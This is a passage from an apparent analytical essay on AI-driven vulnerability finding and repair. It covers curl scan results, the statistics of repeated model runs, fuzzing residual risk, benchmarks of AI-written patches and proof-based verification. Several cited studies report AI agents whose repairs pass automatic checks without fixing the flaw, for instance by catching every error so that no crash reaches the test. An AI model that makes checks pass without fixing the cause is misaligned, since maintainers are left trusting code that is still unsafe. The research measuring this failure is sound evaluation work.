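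That makes 14 vulnerabilities that were in curl both in May and on 24 August. The May scan found one other that the maintainers accepted, so its recall was at most 1 in 15, or about 7%. That maximum will fall with each additional vulnerability found to have been in curl in May. The scan was a single run with a simple setup, and all 14 flaws have low severity. Even so, the maintainers judged each one to be a vulnerability, and the August tools reported none of them.

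According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, the May report listed the parts of curl it covered, including certificate checks for every supported encryption library and the reuse of connections. Three of AISLE's six flaws are in code of these kinds. The report also recorded "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found", but curl contained at least three memory errors at the time. One is in the table, another had been in curl's FTP code since 2010, and the third was introduced in 2022 and makes curl send memory from beyond the end of a buffer.

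A list of the code an agent has covered shows at most that the agent opened that code. Kim and colleagues saw this on a larger scale in Windows, where models often inspected a flawed function without reporting the flaw.

### Chance between runs

A language model usually generates text partly at random, so two runs with the same prompt on the same code can follow different lines of reasoning. One run may find a flaw that the other misses.

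Sean Heelan, a security researcher, measured this with o3, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025). He had already found a use-after-free flaw by hand in the Kerberos login code of ksmbd, a file server inside the Linux kernel. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, enough to understand the flaw, and asked it to look for use-after-free errors. o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs and reported no flaw at all in 66.

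If a single run finds a flaw with probability p, it misses with probability 1 − p. The chance that k independent runs all miss is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 8%, ten runs have a 57% chance of finding the flaw, and it takes 28 runs to reach 90%. But eight successes in 100 is a small sample, and the true p could plausibly be between 4% and 15%. Reaching a 90% chance would then take between 15 and about 55 runs.

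We can use the same numbers to calculate how much a run that finds nothing lowers the probability that the flaw is present. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the code contains this flaw, and uses a system that never reports a flaw that isn't there. After one run without a finding, the probability falls to 48%. After 28 such runs it is still about 9%, whereas a single crashing input would raise it to 100%.

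Being confident in a whole program takes even more runs, because they must find every flaw at least once. If the program contains 20 flaws, each as hard to find as Heelan's, 28 runs will find about 18 of them on average but have only a 13% chance of finding all 20. Raising that chance to 90% takes 63 runs.

The difficulty also depends on how much code the model has to consider. When Heelan gave o3 the code for all of the server's commands, about 12,000 lines, it found the Kerberos flaw once in 100 runs. At that rate, a 90% chance of finding it would take 230 runs. In the reports from those runs, Heelan also came across a similar, previously unknown flaw elsewhere in ksmbd, which is the one in his title.

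o3 is now an old model, and current ones would probably find this flaw far more often. The formula still applies to them, with a higher p for flaws like Heelan's and a low one for whatever is now at the edge of their ability. Anyone who relies on an empty list therefore needs to know how many runs produced it, and how often the same system finds known flaws of comparable difficulty.

### Flaws that every run misses

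Repeating a scan helps find a flaw only if a single run has some chance of finding it. For example, a program might have 30 flaws, with each run having a 50% chance of finding each of the first ten, a 5% chance of finding each of the next ten, and no chance of finding the rest.

| Runs | Flaws found, on average | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 24.5 |
| 10 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 50 | 19.2 | 10.8 |
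| 500 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

After a few hundred runs, further runs find nothing new, though a third of the flaws remain.

A system may have no chance of finding a particular flaw, for several reasons. It may require a demonstration but be unable to build the version that contains the flaw. One of AISLE's August flaws exists only on Windows and macOS, and another requires the wolfSSL library, so a system that tests curl on Linux with OpenSSL can't trigger either. The model may lack information about the rule that the code breaks, or its instructions may exclude that kind of error. A filter that removes doubtful suspicions, like FuzzingBrain V2's examining model, can also reject the same real flaw every time.

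An AI system that has reached the limit of its ability can produce much the same results as one that has found every flaw. In the Windows experiment, Grok 4.7 had almost stopped finding flaws by the end of its budget, yet GPT-6 Sol found more than four times as many in the same components. Someone who saw only Grok's results might have concluded that the components had almost no flaws left.

A different model, tool or person may have a good chance of finding a vulnerability that the first finder could not have found. That is the most natural explanation of what happened to curl in August, but AISLE's computing budget is unknown, and it may have just run its system more often or for longer.

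### Estimating the total from overlap

Two searches of the same code can give an estimate of how many flaws it contains. Biologists use this method to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch another batch and see how many have marks.

Suppose one search finds a flaws, a second finds b, and c flaws appear in both. If the searches are independent, the second should find the first's flaws about as often as it finds any others. Its recall is then roughly c/a. Since it found b flaws in all, the total is about b divided by c/a:

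total ≈ ab/c

The first search found 40 flaws. The second found 30, including 12 of those 40, or 30%. The second search's 30 flaws should also be about 30% of the total, so the total is about 100. The two searches together found 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain.

The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, but in practice some flaws are easier than others for every searcher to find, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose again that there are 100 flaws. Half are easy, with a 70% chance of being found in each search, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. On average, each search finds 40 flaws, and 25 of those are found by both. The formula then gives a total of 64. Since the searches found 55 different flaws, the estimate implies that nine remain, but there are actually 45.

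Flaws that neither search can find don't affect the estimate. Adding 1,000 of them to the example would leave a, b and c unchanged, and the estimate would still be 64. Two systems built on the same model, or on models trained on much the same data, are likely to miss the same flaws. The estimate is then too low, which could lead someone to trust unsafe code. The estimate is too high when searchers divide the work between them, because this reduces the overlap in their findings without changing the number of flaws in the code.

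The curl record doesn't contain the numbers this formula needs. The maintainers fixed what Mythos had found before AISLE searched, so the two sets of findings could hardly overlap, and with no overlap the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. To get an estimate, a project has to let both searches finish on the same version before it fixes anything, or count how many people report the same flaw before it is fixed.

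Duplicate reports do occur. When curl upgraded OpenSSL in its fuzzing setup in June, the fuzzer immediately hit a memory error in OpenSSL. Stenberg reported it privately and learned that somebody at AISLE had already done so. It was only a bug, but fuzzing and an AI system had found it separately. Stenberg expects this kind of overlap, and writes in the post on OSS-Scanner that other people would probably have found its 45 reported problems if Anthropic hadn't. Duplicates within one company's findings, such as those Anthropic removed from its dashboard, are less informative because they mostly show that a system can find the same flaw twice.

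Another method estimates the total number of vulnerabilities from successive searches, with repairs in between. It assumes that the searches take equal effort and each find the same share of what is present, so the second finds fewer only because less is left. If the first finds 40 and the second finds 24, the estimated total is 40²/(40 − 24) = 100. The method does not work for curl's last three releases, which fixed 18, 10 and then 24 vulnerabilities, because the formula gives no sensible total when the count rises. The count rose in the last cycle, even though that cycle was the shortest, because the effort was unequal. The second cycle included the month in which curl accepted no reports, and AISLE's audit supplied most of the vulnerabilities fixed in the third.

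One discovery can also prompt further searches, which increases the number of reports for a while even as the number of flaws left falls. Stenberg describes "an army of AI-using researchers" who, after each new set of flaws is announced, have their models look for similar mistakes or gaps in the repairs. The June release alone fixed three separate problems caused by a dot at the end of a host name.

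### The residual risk of a quiet fuzzer

Fuzzing researchers have worked on the same problem for longer and have developed its theory further. Marcel Böhme, a software security researcher, treats fuzzing as a survey of species, in which each input is a sample and each distinct behaviour of the program is a species. The question is how likely the next input is to reveal a new species.

In the 1940s, Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a way to estimate the chance that the next input will reveal a new behaviour. It divides the number of behaviours that have appeared exactly once by the number of inputs so far. If a fuzzer has sent a million messages to the chat server and 12 behaviours have each occurred once, the chance that the next message reveals something new is about 12 in a million. Each of those 12 behaviours was new when it appeared, so their number shows how often new ones are still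 turning up. A crash that nobody has seen yet would also be a new behaviour, so the chance that the next input triggers one can't be higher than this estimate, apart from sampling error.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz call this chance the residual risk in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021). They point out that modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new code and vary them, so the odds of finding a bug change during the run. A method that assumes constant odds therefore systematically underestimates the risk.

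More important for security, the estimate applies only to the next input this fuzzer would generate, and an attacker chooses inputs differently. Suppose again that the chat server's length check is missing only for messages with one particular four-byte code. A million random messages have about a 0.02% chance of including that code. The fuzzer would almost certainly report a very low residual risk, but an attacker who had read the source code could crash the server with a single message.

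The same counting can help decide when to stop repeating an AI scan. If 20 scans of the same code find 30 different flaws, and 10 of those flaws turned up in only one scan each, the next scan should find about 0.5 new flaws (10/20). If every flaw has turned up in many scans, this system has probably found nearly everything it can. Few published scans give these counts, though reporting them would require no extra scans. A maintainer could use them to decide whether to run the system again, but not to predict what a different system might find.

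Böhme and Falk's *Fuzzing* (2020) reports experiments on several hundred programs. Finding the same bugs twice as fast took twice as many machines, but finding each additional batch of new bugs in the same time took exponentially more. A scan can therefore find nothing while many flaws remain, because finding the next one would take more machines or time than the scan had.

This steep cost also gives a scan that finds nothing some value. An attacker with the same tool and a similar budget is unlikely to find what the defender missed, because the flaws that were cheap to find are gone. The protection lasts until somebody brings a better tool, more money or a different approach, which happened to curl in less than a week.

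### Whether the defects can run out

Mozilla claims that the defects in Firefox are finite and that defenders can now find them all. This amounts to predicting that one day, when a scan finds no defects, we will be able to trust that none remain. The argument requires five steps, and Mozilla states the first three in its essay.

The number of defects is finite for a fixed version of a program and a fixed definition of a defect, but in practice the definition changes. Stenberg complains that libcurl, the form of curl that other programs use, has "an almost infinite number of combinations" of options and calls, and that AI systems will keep trying them and reporting every small oddity as a vulnerability. The maintainers decide which of these count. Since curl now applies a stricter standard, its count could fall in 2027 without any change in the code.

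The second is that Firefox's modular design lets people reason about its correctness, since a reviewer can understand one module without having to understand the whole browser. This helps an AI reviewer as much as a human one, though it helps least with errors that arise between modules, such as curl's high-rated flaw.

The third is that AI can find every category of flaw that a skilled human can. curl's experience is consistent with this. By May, Stenberg had not seen AI report a truly new kind of flaw, but AI tools had found more flaws of the known kinds than anything before them.

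The remaining two steps are implicit. One is the inference that a system able to find every category of flaw will find every flaw. Mythos can recognise a use-after-free, but its May scan of curl missed at least two. A system that finds 90% of the flaws in each category misses the other 10%, and its output doesn't show where those are.

The last step is that repairs remove flaws faster than new code adds them. In a simple model, a program starts with 500 flaws. Each month, defenders find and fix a fifth of the flaws present, and developers add ten. After a year 81 flaws remain, and the number eventually levels off at 50, when defenders fix ten a month and developers add ten. If defenders fixed two fifths a month, the number would level off at 25, but it would return to 50 if developers also added twice as many flaws. In this model, the number reaches zero only if developers stop adding flaws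 or defenders find and fix every one within the month.

Better AI systems for finding vulnerabilities can thus make a program much safer, but a scan that finds nothing still doesn't guarantee that the program is secure. This weaker version of Mozilla's claim is easier to defend, and it may be all that a browser's defenders need. It is not enough to support the argument that AI makes code easy to check, because that argument treats an empty scan as a reason to accept code that no person has examined.

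### Sparse or dense

Long before language models could find vulnerabilities, people disagreed about whether software runs out of them. If vulnerabilities are sparse, each repair removes a noticeable share of what attackers could use, but fixing a few hundred makes little difference if they are dense.

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), security engineer Eric Rescorla questioned whether finding vulnerabilities in a program leaves significantly fewer to find. If it does, people should find fewer as the program ages. Rescorla looked for such a decline in public records and could not rule out that the rate of discovery stays constant for years. In that case, publishing vulnerabilities might help attackers more than fixing them helps users.

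Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter replied with a closer study of one operating system, OpenBSD, in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They traced the vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years to the versions that introduced them, which let them separate old code from new. The rate at which people found flaws in the oldest code fell significantly, which supports the view that the supply of flaws is limited. But the decline was slow. People took at least 2.6 years to find half of the flaws that were present at the start and eventually reported, and these old flaws made up 62% of all reports in the study.

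Both studies used the number of reports as a sign of how many flaws were left. This works only if the amount and quality of searching stay roughly steady, and in 2026 neither did. The curl project published 51 vulnerabilities in its own code between June and October, compared with 188 in all the years up to the May scan. This shows that earlier searches had missed many vulnerabilities, but not that curl's vulnerabilities are dense, because a large but limited stock would produce the same burst when better tools arrived. Firefox's 271 fixes in one release are ambiguous for the same reason.

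The age of new findings may be a better sign than their number. Stenberg is convinced that the flood of reports will end, perhaps in six months or perhaps in four years, and proposes tracking the median age of newly reported vulnerabilities. Once searchers have found nearly all the old flaws, most new reports should concern recent mistakes. In June the median for curl's vulnerabilities was still over six years. AISLE's six August findings had a median age of about four years, but six are too few to indicate a trend.

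The median could also fall because developers had started to add flaws faster, with the old ones still in place. Dividing the reports by age, as Ozment and Schechter did, avoids this problem because the number of old flaws found in a year doesn't depend on how much new code people write. If that number fell towards zero while several strong and different systems kept searching as hard as before, it would be good evidence that the old code had few flaws left that any of them could find. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*, written two days after the release with 24 vulnerabilities, reported five more.

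## Whether a repair is correct

Finding a flaw protects nobody until somebody repairs it, and AI systems now write repairs too. These repairs are new AI-written code, so they directly test the argument that code can be checked with little effort. They are an easy test in one respect, because an input that triggers the flaw often exists before anyone starts writing the repair.

A correct repair removes the flaw, keeps the rest of the program working and adds no new flaw. For the chat server, one line that rejects any n above 16 does all three. But a model might enlarge the space for the name from 16 bytes to 400. The 400-byte message that crashed the server would then fit, and the existing tests would still pass because they use ordinary names, but a name of 401 bytes would still overwrite the neighbouring memory.

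A repair is correct if no input triggers the flaw any longer and every harmless input still gets the right result. One input was enough to prove the flaw, but rerunning it after the repair tests only one case of the first requirement and none of the second, so a server that refused every message would pass.

Even researchers' collections of past repairs contain mistakes of this kind. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to the graphics library Skia that one collection had labelled as the repair of a memory error. The change only altered the fuzzer's input format, so the old input no longer triggered the error, but the error was still there.

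### Repairs in the AI Cyber Challenge

The seven finalists in DARPA's contest together repaired 43 planted flaws, taking 45 minutes on average, according to Carney's slides. That is 68% of the 63 flaws DARPA now counts, and 11 fewer than the systems found. The organisers tested each repair against the triggering inputs from all seven teams, a stricter test than using only the repairing team's inputs.

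Zhang and colleagues then measured how often a repair passes every automatic check but is still wrong. For each planted flaw, they gave two agents a triggering input and a sanitizer report. The agents were Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a simple agent designed for security repairs. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. The automatic checks built the repaired program, reran the triggering input and ran functional tests. Two reviewers independently examined the repairs that passed.

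| Agent | Passed every automatic check | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 | 20 (37.7%) |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 31 | 26 (45.6%) |

Each agent ran three times on every flaw, and Zhang and colleagues combined the results, so a single run would probably have repaired fewer flaws. The two agents used $341 of model time, and reviewing their repairs by hand took two person-weeks.

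The share of repairs that were correct ranged from 100% for Shellphish to 83.8% for Team Atlanta, 79.2% for Trail of Bits, 31.7% for Theori and 23.3% for the Fuzzing Brain team. Zhang and colleagues caution that Shellphish had not necessarily solved the problem. They attribute its score partly to strict filtering, which included five minutes of fuzzing after each repair, and partly to which challenges the system happened to repair.

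The sample was also small. Shellphish earned 54.3 points for repairs at three to six points each, so it scored on between 10 and 18 repairs. A system that gets 85% of repairs right would have about a 20% chance of getting 10 out of 10, and about a 5% chance of getting 18 out of 18.

The two lowest figures come mostly from bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the two systems with these figures generated many repairs in parallel without removing duplicates. Both systems also sometimes submitted repairs for flaws they had never demonstrated, so they had no triggering input to test those repairs against.

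### How repairs go wrong

Members of the winning team repeated the experiment in early 2026 with ten combinations of newer models and agent software. They read all 630 resulting repairs and found 145 that had passed the automatic checks but were wrong (Team Atlanta, *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, 2026). They sorted these by type of error, and some had more than one.

| Kind of error | Repairs |
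|---|---|
| Changes or breaks normal behaviour | 55 |
| Suppresses the symptom and leaves the cause | 38 |
| Adds a check that is too weak or incomplete | 28 |
| Relies on a function or type that it should not trust | 15 |
| Uses the wrong kind of protection | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed about whether it was wrong | 4 |

A repair can change behaviour in ways that the tests don't cover. One repair to libavif, an image library, stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The library's colour conversion uses neighbouring pixels, and the repair mishandled them.

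Agents tend to suppress the symptom when the crash happens far from the mistake that causes it. Some of the planted flaws in PDFBox made the program loop forever, and agents often added a fixed limit on the number of passes. This stops the loop but leaves the mistake that kept it going. In an account of the contest, Team Atlanta describes a cruder repair that wraps a Java program's entry points in code that catches every error, so that no crash reaches the test.

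Other repairs fix one path to the flaw and leave the rest open. In systemd, a faulty memory routine left behind a pointer to memory that was no longer in use. Some agents cleared the pointer in one function that called the routine instead of correcting the routine itself, so other functions that called it could still run into the same problem.

A repair can also add a bug. In shadowsocks, one agent inserted an extra statement that made part of the encoding code unreachable. Another agent's repair to systemd removed a line that releases memory, so the program leaked it.

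Some mistakes come from not knowing the project. One of Wireshark's planted flaws closely resembles the one in the chat server, in that the program uses a length supplied by the packet's sender without checking it. Many agents wrote repairs that still relied on that length because they didn't recognize which length Wireshark had verified.

Suppressing a crash can leave users worse off, as a flaw in mruby shows. mruby, a lightweight version of the programming language Ruby, translates each program into simple instructions and then executes them. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the translator should pack them into a list, but in one situation it miscounted and left 15 arguments unpacked. The code that executes the instructions then treated the first argument as the list and read outside its memory. mruby's developers corrected the count.

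An AI agent instead added a check, at the place where the program had crashed, that the first argument was a list. This stopped the reported crash, but Shen and colleagues point out that other routines read arguments in the same way and still lack the check. The repaired program also silently computes a wrong answer when the first argument happens to be a list, because it unpacks that list as if it held all the arguments. No sanitizer can detect this error, although one could detect the original flaw.

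### Stronger checks

Shen and colleagues' test, PatchBench, shows how much stricter checking can change the results. It contains 213 flaws from 32 C and C++ projects. The correct repair always lies outside the functions named in the crash report, so these flaws are harder to repair than most. On an older test, about 25% of agents' repairs were so close to the developers' published ones that the models were probably remembering them. To make this harder, Shen and colleagues moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it.

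The three best agents almost always stopped the original crash, but many of their repairs failed other checks. OpenHands, listed in the table, is open-source agent software.

| Check | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original triggering input | 97.2% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| All known triggering inputs | 81.7% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Behaviour on harmless inputs, and unit tests | 70.9% | 70.0% | 68.1% |
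| All of the above | 59.2% | 58.2% | 56.8% |

Across all 11 agents, 83.1% of repairs stopped the original crash, but 45.3% passed all the checks. Stopping the original crash was also a poor guide to how the agents ranked overall. OpenHands with GPT-5 came fourth on that measure but eighth when all the checks were counted.

**Several triggering inputs.** A fuzzer can start from the known input and look for others that trigger the same flaw. Shen and colleagues used one that stays close to the original path through the program, and it found a median of 33 more inputs per flaw. For the chat server, these would probably include a name longer than 400 bytes, which would expose the repair that only enlarged the space. The method misses any route to the flaw that the fuzzer didn't take, and it can't detect a repair that breaks something else.

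**Fuzzing after the repair.** Fuzzing the repaired program can reach code that the repair added, which inputs collected earlier may miss. It may therefore expose new crashes as well as an incomplete repair, though it still has the usual blind spots of fuzzing. Zhang and colleagues observe that the more accurate finalists used several triggering inputs, fuzzing after the repair or a model's review of its own work. However, the Fuzzing Brain team also fuzzed its repairs and had the lowest accuracy, so the contest doesn't show how much this check contributes alone.

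A second model can judge whether a repair addresses the cause of a vulnerability, which no crash test does directly. But it can make the same mistake as the model that wrote the repair. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) examined 1,030 outputs from seven agent systems and confirmed 170 that passed functional checks but contained a vulnerability. In one case, an agent was asked to stop a program from passing a user's text to the operating system as a command. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call, and the tests didn't catch this because they used only harmless text.

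Some of the seven systems included a model acting as a reviewer, and these reviewers failed to stop the 170 bad outputs. This is weaker evidence against reviewers than it sounds, because Bai and colleagues studied only outputs that had got through, so their sample can't show how many others the reviewers stopped. The study also used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model.

Models seem to do better when they can compare several repairs. Team Atlanta had GPT-5.3 Codex choose the best of several repairs that different agents had written for the same flaw. On flaws where at least one candidate was wrong, its choices nearly always beat the best single agent, and using more than three candidates brought no reliable gain. But the model had to choose a repair even if all the candidates were wrong.

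One way to check a repair is to run two versions of the program on many harmless inputs and compare the results. Shen and colleagues compared each agent's repair with a version they had repaired correctly by hand. Without this comparison, the agents' scores would have been 8.1 points higher on average. The comparison also raised few false alarms. Of the repairs by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, 18 failed only this check, and manual review found that all 18 were wrong.

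In ordinary use, a new flaw has no known correct repair, so the repaired program has to be compared with the flawed one. A difference in behavior may then be what the repair was meant to achieve. For example, the correct repair to mruby changes the results of some calls that never crashed, and someone who knows how Ruby should behave has to recognize that the new results are correct.

Some bad repairs pass all of PatchBench's checks. Shen and colleagues manually reviewed repairs that had passed, and about 7% of those by Codex and by Atlantis, Team Atlanta's contest system, still left part of the vulnerability's cause in place.

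### Gains with newer models

Newer models write better repairs. On the contest's 63 flaws, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 33 correct repairs in 2025. The best combinations in Team Atlanta's 2026 rerun produced about 45, and the share of passing repairs that were correct rose from about 62% to 80%. The true gain may be larger, because the older result drew on three runs and each newer combination ran only once.

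An accuracy of 80% is still too low for anyone to merge repairs without reading them. If each repair independently has an 80% chance of being correct, the chance that ten repairs are all correct is about 11%.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) compared three Claude models on 112 old bugs in 84 projects. When developers repair a bug, they often add tests for how the program should behave around it. Le and colleagues hid these tests from the models and also ran them on the finished repairs.

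| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the project's existing tests | Passed the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

The new tests can detect repairs that stop a crash but break intended behavior. For example, PHP's range function, which produces a list of values between two endpoints, crashed when one endpoint was a number and the other an empty array. A cautious repair could reject any pair in which either endpoint isn't text. This stops the crash and passes all the older tests, but it also rejects a number paired with a numeral written as text, which PHP deliberately accepts. The developers' new test includes such a pair, so this repair would fail it.

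Of the repairs that stopped a crash, about a third of Opus 4.7's and 44% of Sonnet 4.0's failed the developers' new tests. Some of these failures may not be security problems, because the tests can also enforce a project's conventions or a design choice that another developer might have made differently. But the existing tests were clearly a poor check, since nearly every repair passed them, including many that failed the new ones.

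PatchBench compares two OpenAI models in the same agent software, OpenHands. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped 98.1% of the original crashes, only slightly more than GPT-5's 96.2%, but it scored 58.2% on the full set of checks, compared with 42.3% for GPT-5. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw helped much less than changing the model, taking Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol from 59.2% to 61.5%. Of the 213 tasks, 67 were not solved by any agent in the main test.

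Recent models also struggled with complicated repairs. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities disclosed in the spring of 2026, including one in the Linux kernel and one in Chrome. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known way to attack the flaw and did not wrongly change the software's behaviour. Both models had a low success rate. The title of Bressers's (2026) interview with Hoodlet, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, puts the failure rate at half.

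Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to change a program's behaviour, add a vulnerability or hide one than to fix the intended vulnerability. Their evidence is too narrow for such a general claim. They chose six flaws whose official repairs were complicated, and in some runs they deliberately gave the models incomplete or incorrect information. The two models also graded the repairs. Because they differed systematically in how they graded their own work, the researchers averaged their grades and had people look at the disagreements.

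None of these studies tested the GPT-6 models, which may do better.

### Repairs in real projects

Google DeepMind (2025) announced that CodeMender, its AI repair agent, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, some of them to projects as large as 4.5 million lines of code. This shows that the agent can write repairs that maintainers accept. The announcement doesn't include how many repairs CodeMender attempted or how many the maintainers rejected, so we can't calculate a success rate from it.

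In July 2026 Google began offering CodeMender to customers as a managed service. Poireault (2026) reported in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* that the agent builds and runs attacks in the customer's sandbox to confirm that a vulnerability is exploitable. The same month, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz. When the fuzzing service finds a memory error in a C or C++ project, CodeMender now looks for the cause and writes a repair, which Google attaches to the bug report.

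Google checks these repairs with an automated process, which confirms that the repaired program compiles, the crash is gone and the functional tests still pass (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*). In 2025, 20 of Claude Code's 53 repairs passed much the same checks but were wrong. As a safeguard, Google's engineers also review the proposed repairs before maintainers see them, which Kilian and Ingram call a temporary measure for the trial period.

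They also acknowledge that many maintainers have received large numbers of AI-written repairs that take more effort to review than they are worth. Google sends no repairs to projects that restrict AI-written code, and any project can opt out.

curl's maintainers received suggested repairs with many of the 45 findings that Anthropic's scanner reported in November. A few were almost exactly what the code needed, Stenberg writes, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the repair. When Stenberg described the results later that month, the maintainers had still not dealt with 11 of the reported bugs.

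## Proving code correct

PatchBench tested repairs more strictly than most, but it still passed some that left the cause of a flaw in place, because it could run each repaired program on only a limited set of inputs. A proof can cover inputs that nobody has run. However, it shows only that the code meets its specification, and until recently few projects had the resources to produce one.

### What a certificate of correctness contains

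*AlgoVeri* (2026), a test of AI-written proofs, treats a verified program as three things: the code, a specification, and a proof that the code meets the specification. A fourth thing, a small program called a proof checker, goes through the proof step by step. The repaired chat server might look like this:

```
n = read_length(message)              // 0 to 65,535
if n > 16 then reject(message)
else copy(name, message.text, n)
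```

Its specification could be a single sentence: for every message, the server writes only to positions 0 to 15 of the space for the name.

The proof has two cases. If n is above 16, the server rejects the message and copies nothing. Otherwise, the copy fills positions 0 to n − 1, and n − 1 is at most 15. These cases cover every length, so the proof is complete. The proof would stay the same length if the length field grew from two bytes to eight, although a tester would then have 18 quintillion lengths to check. For the original code, which lacks the check, the proof fails at the step "n − 1 is at most 15" because nothing limits n to 16.

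Loops take more work because a program may repeat one any number of times. The usual method is to find an invariant, a fact that is true before the loop starts and that each pass preserves, so it is still true whenever the loop ends. For a loop that copies one byte at a time, the invariant might be that the number of bytes copied never exceeds n. Finding invariants is often the hardest part of a proof.

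A scan that finds no vulnerabilities is strong evidence only if the scanner has high recall, but a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. If a poor model fails 499 times and then produces a proof that the checker accepts, that proof is as valid as an expert's.

### Why no tool can decide every program

No tool can take any program and always answer correctly whether it ever writes outside its memory. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 work on a closely related question, whether a program ever stops.

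Suppose somebody built a tool that could correctly predict whether any program will write outside its memory. A programmer could then write a program called Contrary that runs the tool on its own source code and does the opposite of what the tool predicts. If the tool outputs "safe", Contrary writes outside its memory. If the tool outputs "unsafe", Contrary stops without doing so. The tool is wrong either way, so it can't exist. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every question about what a program computes, except questions that have the same answer for all programs.

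Strictly, the result applies to computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a tool could in principle check them all. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, about 10^2466, which is far too many to check in practice.

The result rules out one tool that always answers and is right about every program. It doesn't stop anyone from proving things about a particular program, as with the chat server. Some programs are very hard, though, even when they are short:

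1. Start with any positive whole number.
2. If it is even, halve it. If it is odd, triple it and add one.
3. Stop on reaching 1, and otherwise go back to step 2.

Proving that this program stops for every starting number would prove the Collatz conjecture, which was still open in the summer of 2026. Few people need to verify such a program. Programmers can choose to write code whose correctness is easy to prove, and a tool can be useful even if it sometimes stops without an answer.

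### Between testing and proof

Two families of tools cover more than testing does and need less human effort than a full proof. Each has to give something up.

A sound static analyser covers every run of a program at once by tracking approximations. For the chat server, it might record only the range of possible values for n. The range is 0 to 65,535 when the message arrives and 0 to 16 after the check, so the copy is safe. Any error in the range makes it too wide, never too narrow. If the analyser reports nothing, the program therefore has no error of the kind it looks for, assuming the analyser itself works. However, it can raise false alarms. If the server looked up the permitted length in a table, the analyser might lose track of the range and report an error in correct code.

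Enough tuning can eliminate an analyser's false alarms. In 2003 Astrée, an analyser that Patrick Cousot and colleagues developed in Paris, proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 was free of run-time errors such as overflows. The program had 132,000 lines of C, but its code was unusually regular, and the developers had adapted Astrée to programs of that type.

Bounded checking instead leaves long runs unchecked. It turns everything a program can do within a set number of steps into one large logical formula, whose solutions are the inputs that cause an error. A solver then searches for a solution, and if there is none, no input causes the error within that many steps. Suppose the chat server counts messages in a single byte and fails when the count passes 255. A check limited to ten messages would cover everything those messages could contain and still miss the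 flaw.

| Method | What a clean result establishes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and fuzzing | No detected error on the inputs tried | Untried inputs |
| Bounded checking | No error on any input within a set number of steps | Longer runs |
| Sound static analysis | No error of certain general kinds | False alarms |
| Proof | The code meets its specification on every input the specification covers | Writing the specification and the proof |

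Some tools combine these methods, such as Veil, from Ilya Sergey's group at the National University of Singapore. Veil looks for a sequence of events that breaks a protocol between computers, and can also produce a full proof that no such sequence exists. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* that the group used Veil on a protocol called Rabia and found an inconsistency in an earlier verification, which two other tools had missed.

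### A compression library with a proof

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so a person or an AI can write a program and prove things about it in the same system. A part of Lean called the kernel checks the proofs. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit organisation that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean. Claude had no special training in proving theorems and got little human guidance. Ten agents did the work, according to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*.

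The agents first wrote a readable version of the compression format. They ran zlib's existing tests on it, then stated its main properties as theorems and proved them. When de Moura wrote about the result, called lean-zip, in February, work was still under way on a faster version and a proof that it matches the readable one.

The main theorem concerns a round trip. If anyone compresses some data of less than one gigabyte and then decompresses the result, they get the original data back, whichever compression level they choose. In symbols, for every sequence of bytes d and every level ℓ:

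if |d| < 2^30, then decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = ok(d)

Here |d| is the number of bytes in d, and "ok" means decompression succeeded instead of returning an error. The number of inputs this covers has about 2.6 billion digits.

The one-gigabyte limit is there for the proof and is not part of the zlib format. Lean requires a guarantee that a function will stop before anyone can reason about it in a proof. A common way to provide this is to give the function a fixed supply of steps, known as fuel, and have it return an error if the fuel runs out. The limit ensures that the function has enough fuel. De Moura calls the limit a by-product of the way the AI built the proof, and thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it. A later presentation by Lean's developers includes a version that lets the caller choose the maximum size.

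### What the round-trip theorem leaves open

A "compressor" that does nothing also satisfies the theorem. Define

compress(d, ℓ) = d  
decompress(x) = ok(x)

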